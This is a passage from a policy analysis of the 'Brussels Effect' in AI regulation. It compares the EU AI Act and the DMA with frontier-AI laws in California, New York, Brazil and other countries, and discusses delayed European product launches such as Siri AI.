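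The delays have since become rarer. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that a developer delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that developers now have better compliance teams and more commercial reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models. But some developers, including Anthropic with Mythos, released models only to selected organisations. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Its figures stop before August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, so they don't cover any response to that power.

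### Features that reached Europe late

In Europe, companies have been more willing to withhold features than whole models. Most of the well-known cases date from 2024 and early 2025, and in nearly all of them the company eventually launched the product there.

| Product | Wait in the EU after the US launch | Law involved | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI chatbot | 18 months | GDPR | Launched in 2025 |
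| Google's AI Overviews | About nine months | Google cited several EU laws | In eight member states by April 2025 |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | About a month | OpenAI gave no clear legal reason | Across the EU in October 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence | About five months | Digital Markets Act | Launched in spring 2025 |

Meta blamed its delay on the Irish data protection regulator's requests about training on Europeans' posts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported in April 2025 that Meta had also withheld its Llama 4 models from Europe while releasing them everywhere else.

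People disagree about why companies delay launches in Europe. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers suspected companies of doing so to make a political point, while the companies said they were being careful. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb said developers should make products safe enough to launch in Europe. The length of a delay doesn't show the motive, because real legal doubt and an attempt to put pressure on Brussels could both cause a long one.

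In the most prominent case of 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, on 8 June and said it would not offer it on iPhones or iPads in the EU that autumn. Apple builds the assistant partly on Google's technology, so the decision also delayed Europeans' access to a frontier developer's work through Apple's product.

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. It objected that it would have to let any virtual assistant access users' data without essential protections. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) covers both sides' accounts of the failed talks. Apple said the Commission had rejected its plan to phase in a solution over 18 months. Commission spokesman Regnier replied that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, and that this would have given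 Siri AI an advantage over every other assistant on the iPhone.

The AI Act almost certainly did not cause the delay of Siri AI in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* confirmed that Europeans would get the assistant on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, but the Commission has applied the DMA's strictest platform duties only to the iPhone and iPad operating systems.

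In October, van Genabith (2026) reported in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought Siri AI would take at least another five months to reach Europe, and that Apple was using the delay to put pressure on the Commission. A month later, mobiFlip called the situation "optimistic" in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), but doubted Apple's explanation. It pointed out that Google offers Gemini in Europe without certain extras, and suspected that Siri AI wasn't finished anyway.

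Even if Apple gives in, it may make the change only in Europe. When the DMA required Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them only in the EU. Apple can tell where a customer is and has a lot to lose by opening its system elsewhere, so it has a strong incentive to build a separate European version.

### Measures that companies apply everywhere

Some practices that EU law requires are already common worldwide. The clearest example is the AI Act's requirement, from August 2026, that companies mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Google introduced an invisible watermark, SynthID, in August 2023, and OpenAI began attaching metadata to its images in February 2024 to identify their origin.

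EU law is unlikely to have been the main cause. Seven American companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop such marks, five months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO note that China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata since September 2025. South Korea and California also have rules on marking. A company that sells in all these places would probably mark its content everywhere even if the EU repealed its rule.

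OpenAI and Google offered copyright opt-outs before the AI Act's copyright duty began in 2025. Website owners anywhere in the world have been able to opt out of OpenAI's web crawling since August 2023, and Google offered a similar control a month later. A 2019 EU rule that lets copyright holders opt out of data mining may have contributed. But publishers were also threatening to sue in American courts, which gave developers another reason to offer an opt-out.

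OpenAI's addition of harmful manipulation to its governance framework is still stronger evidence of EU influence than content marking or the copyright opt-out, because neither of those is as clearly linked to an EU rule.

### Laws on the most capable models

Legislatures outside Europe have adopted rules much like the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. Brazil's Senate passed a broader AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

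| | Threshold | Safety framework | Incident deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 10^25 operations | Required by the code; sent to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Required and published | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
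| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Required and published | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Brazil's bill, Senate version | No compute figure | Documented tests and risk management | Left to the regulator | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes laws of this kind as an emerging global baseline. These laws require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all the laws the paper covers also require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights, and most protect whistleblowers.

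The similarity doesn't prove that Americans copied the EU. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, about six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act with its lower figure. If either side borrowed the idea of regulating by training compute, it was probably the EU. California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, used the same threshold and would have required a written safety protocol and a report within 72 hours of an incident. Legislators introduced it in February 2024, more than a year before the EU's code was finished, and the governor vetoed it that September.

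New York's law followed the American model even more closely. Governor Hochul said that it built on California's framework. The legislature's version of June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul negotiated these down.

The companies' own promises are another common source. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risks. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany could all draw on those promises and on the documents the companies wrote to keep them. Companies also resist a law less when it turns an existing promise into a duty than when it requires something new.

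European rules may still have had some influence on SB 53. California's 15-day reporting deadline matches the AI Act's general deadline for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, though this could be a coincidence. The EU's code also made it harder for companies to argue that such rules were unworkable, because several had signed it two months before California's governor approved SB 53.

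The EU's and California's fines differ far more than the duties they enforce. For a developer with a turnover of $60 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.8 billion, while California's is $1 million per violation. Such a company could ignore the cost of California's fine, though perhaps not the lawsuit and publicity that would come with it.

### Where other legislatures followed, and where they didn't

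Brazil comes closest to copying the EU. Its bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including publishing a summary of the training data. The penalty formula comes from Brazil's data protection law, which legislators had modelled on the GDPR. CEPA named Brazil and Canada as the major economies moving closest to the EU's approach, but Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Privacy Laws & Business cites Chile as another country borrowing from the EU AI Act.

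Other governments considered the EU's approach and chose a lighter one. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes the technology, asks companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines. India issued guidelines that November and relied on its existing laws. South Korea borrowed much of the AI Act's structure but set very small penalties. Britain still has no general AI law.

Australia may be the start of a second wave of countries adopting rules like the EU's. CEPA suggested that one headline-grabbing failure, such as a fatal accident with a driverless car, could lead politicians to use the EU's law as a template. OpenAI's Medicare breach led Australia to plan binding standards. The plan resembles the EU's code in several respects, but the government was responding to a domestic incident and could also draw on the American laws.

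The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. One proposal would have restricted state AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order can discourage legislatures from passing new AI laws, although it can't repeal existing ones.

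If this campaign succeeded, EU rules would lose the support they get from state laws. A developer that has to write a safety framework for California can meet the EU's requirement with little extra work. Without the Californian duty, it would have more reason to treat the framework as a European formality. But Congress might replace the state laws with a national one, and CSIS wants Congress to learn from both state and foreign rules. A federal law would probably change developers' behaviour more than copies of the AI Act in many other countries would.

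### What scholars make of it

Bradford was optimistic in 2023. Crum quotes her view that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect", but points out that she wrote before the EU adopted the Act and that her book never mentions ChatGPT.

Crum's own assessment, from August 2025, is more sceptical. The EU wrote the GDPR with decades of privacy law to draw on and a fairly clear idea of the harm it wanted to prevent. The risks of AI are much less certain, so governments have more reason to experiment than to adopt another government's rules. Crum also notes that the declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 echoed many of the Act's concerns without naming it as an inspiration, and that the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Crum was forecasting from the nature of the technology and the text of the Act, and said it was too early to measure the results.

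One legal commentary, cited in the study of privacy policies, calls the idea that EU rules spread abroad a "Brussels Mirage". *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, an essay in the Network Law Review, is also sceptical but describes several ways parts of the Act could still spread.

The case for a strong effect rests more on companies than on legislatures. In *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a master's thesis from Vienna, Gmeiner (2026) argues that American firms extend AI Act compliance to all their users, as Bradford's theory predicts. Gmeiner adds that Congress could not easily copy some of the Act's duties, because they would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Companies can adopt the same practices voluntarily without that conflict, so if Gmeiner is right, EU rules could influence American companies even where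 American legislators can't pass similar ones. But companies will maintain two versions when a rule affects a valuable feature, as with Siri AI and the DMA.

Others agree that EU rules spread but think this does harm. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that poorer countries adopted GDPR-style laws to keep access to the European market and lost innovation as a result. ITIF wants these countries to have alternatives for AI. Its evidence is mostly about privacy law, so it doesn't show much about whether the AI Act is spreading in the same way. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, whose work Crum summarises, argue instead that the Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which protect fundamental rights poorly, so other countries could copy the Act faithfully and still get weak protection.

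*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, takes the Foundation's figures as a sign that it is too soon to dismiss the effect. It also concedes that "influence is not the same as impact". That caution seems right, because the study covers what companies write about themselves.

### Which rules have spread

The rules that have spread furthest require safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models. They spread because complying costs a large developer little, several governments wanted them at about the same time, and the companies had already promised to do much of what they require. For the same reasons, the EU deserves only part of the credit. It probably contributed mainly details, such as deadlines of a few days for reporting the worst incidents and a requirement to consider the risk of manipulation.

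Few legislatures require training-data summaries, but people everywhere can read the ones that developers publish for the EU.

The rules that have mostly stayed in Europe either cost companies more or give officials real power over them. No American state can fine a developer a share of its worldwide turnover, as the EU can. The DMA's equal-access requirement has led companies to build separate versions for Europe or withhold features there. Brazil's bill would ban some uses of AI, as the EU does, but South Korea's law includes no such bans.

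The power to examine a model has spread least. The EU's AI Office has that power, while California and New York rely mainly on what developers report. Australia plans to have its institute test models, but until Australia passes a law, developers have little reason to prepare for compulsory inspections outside the EU.
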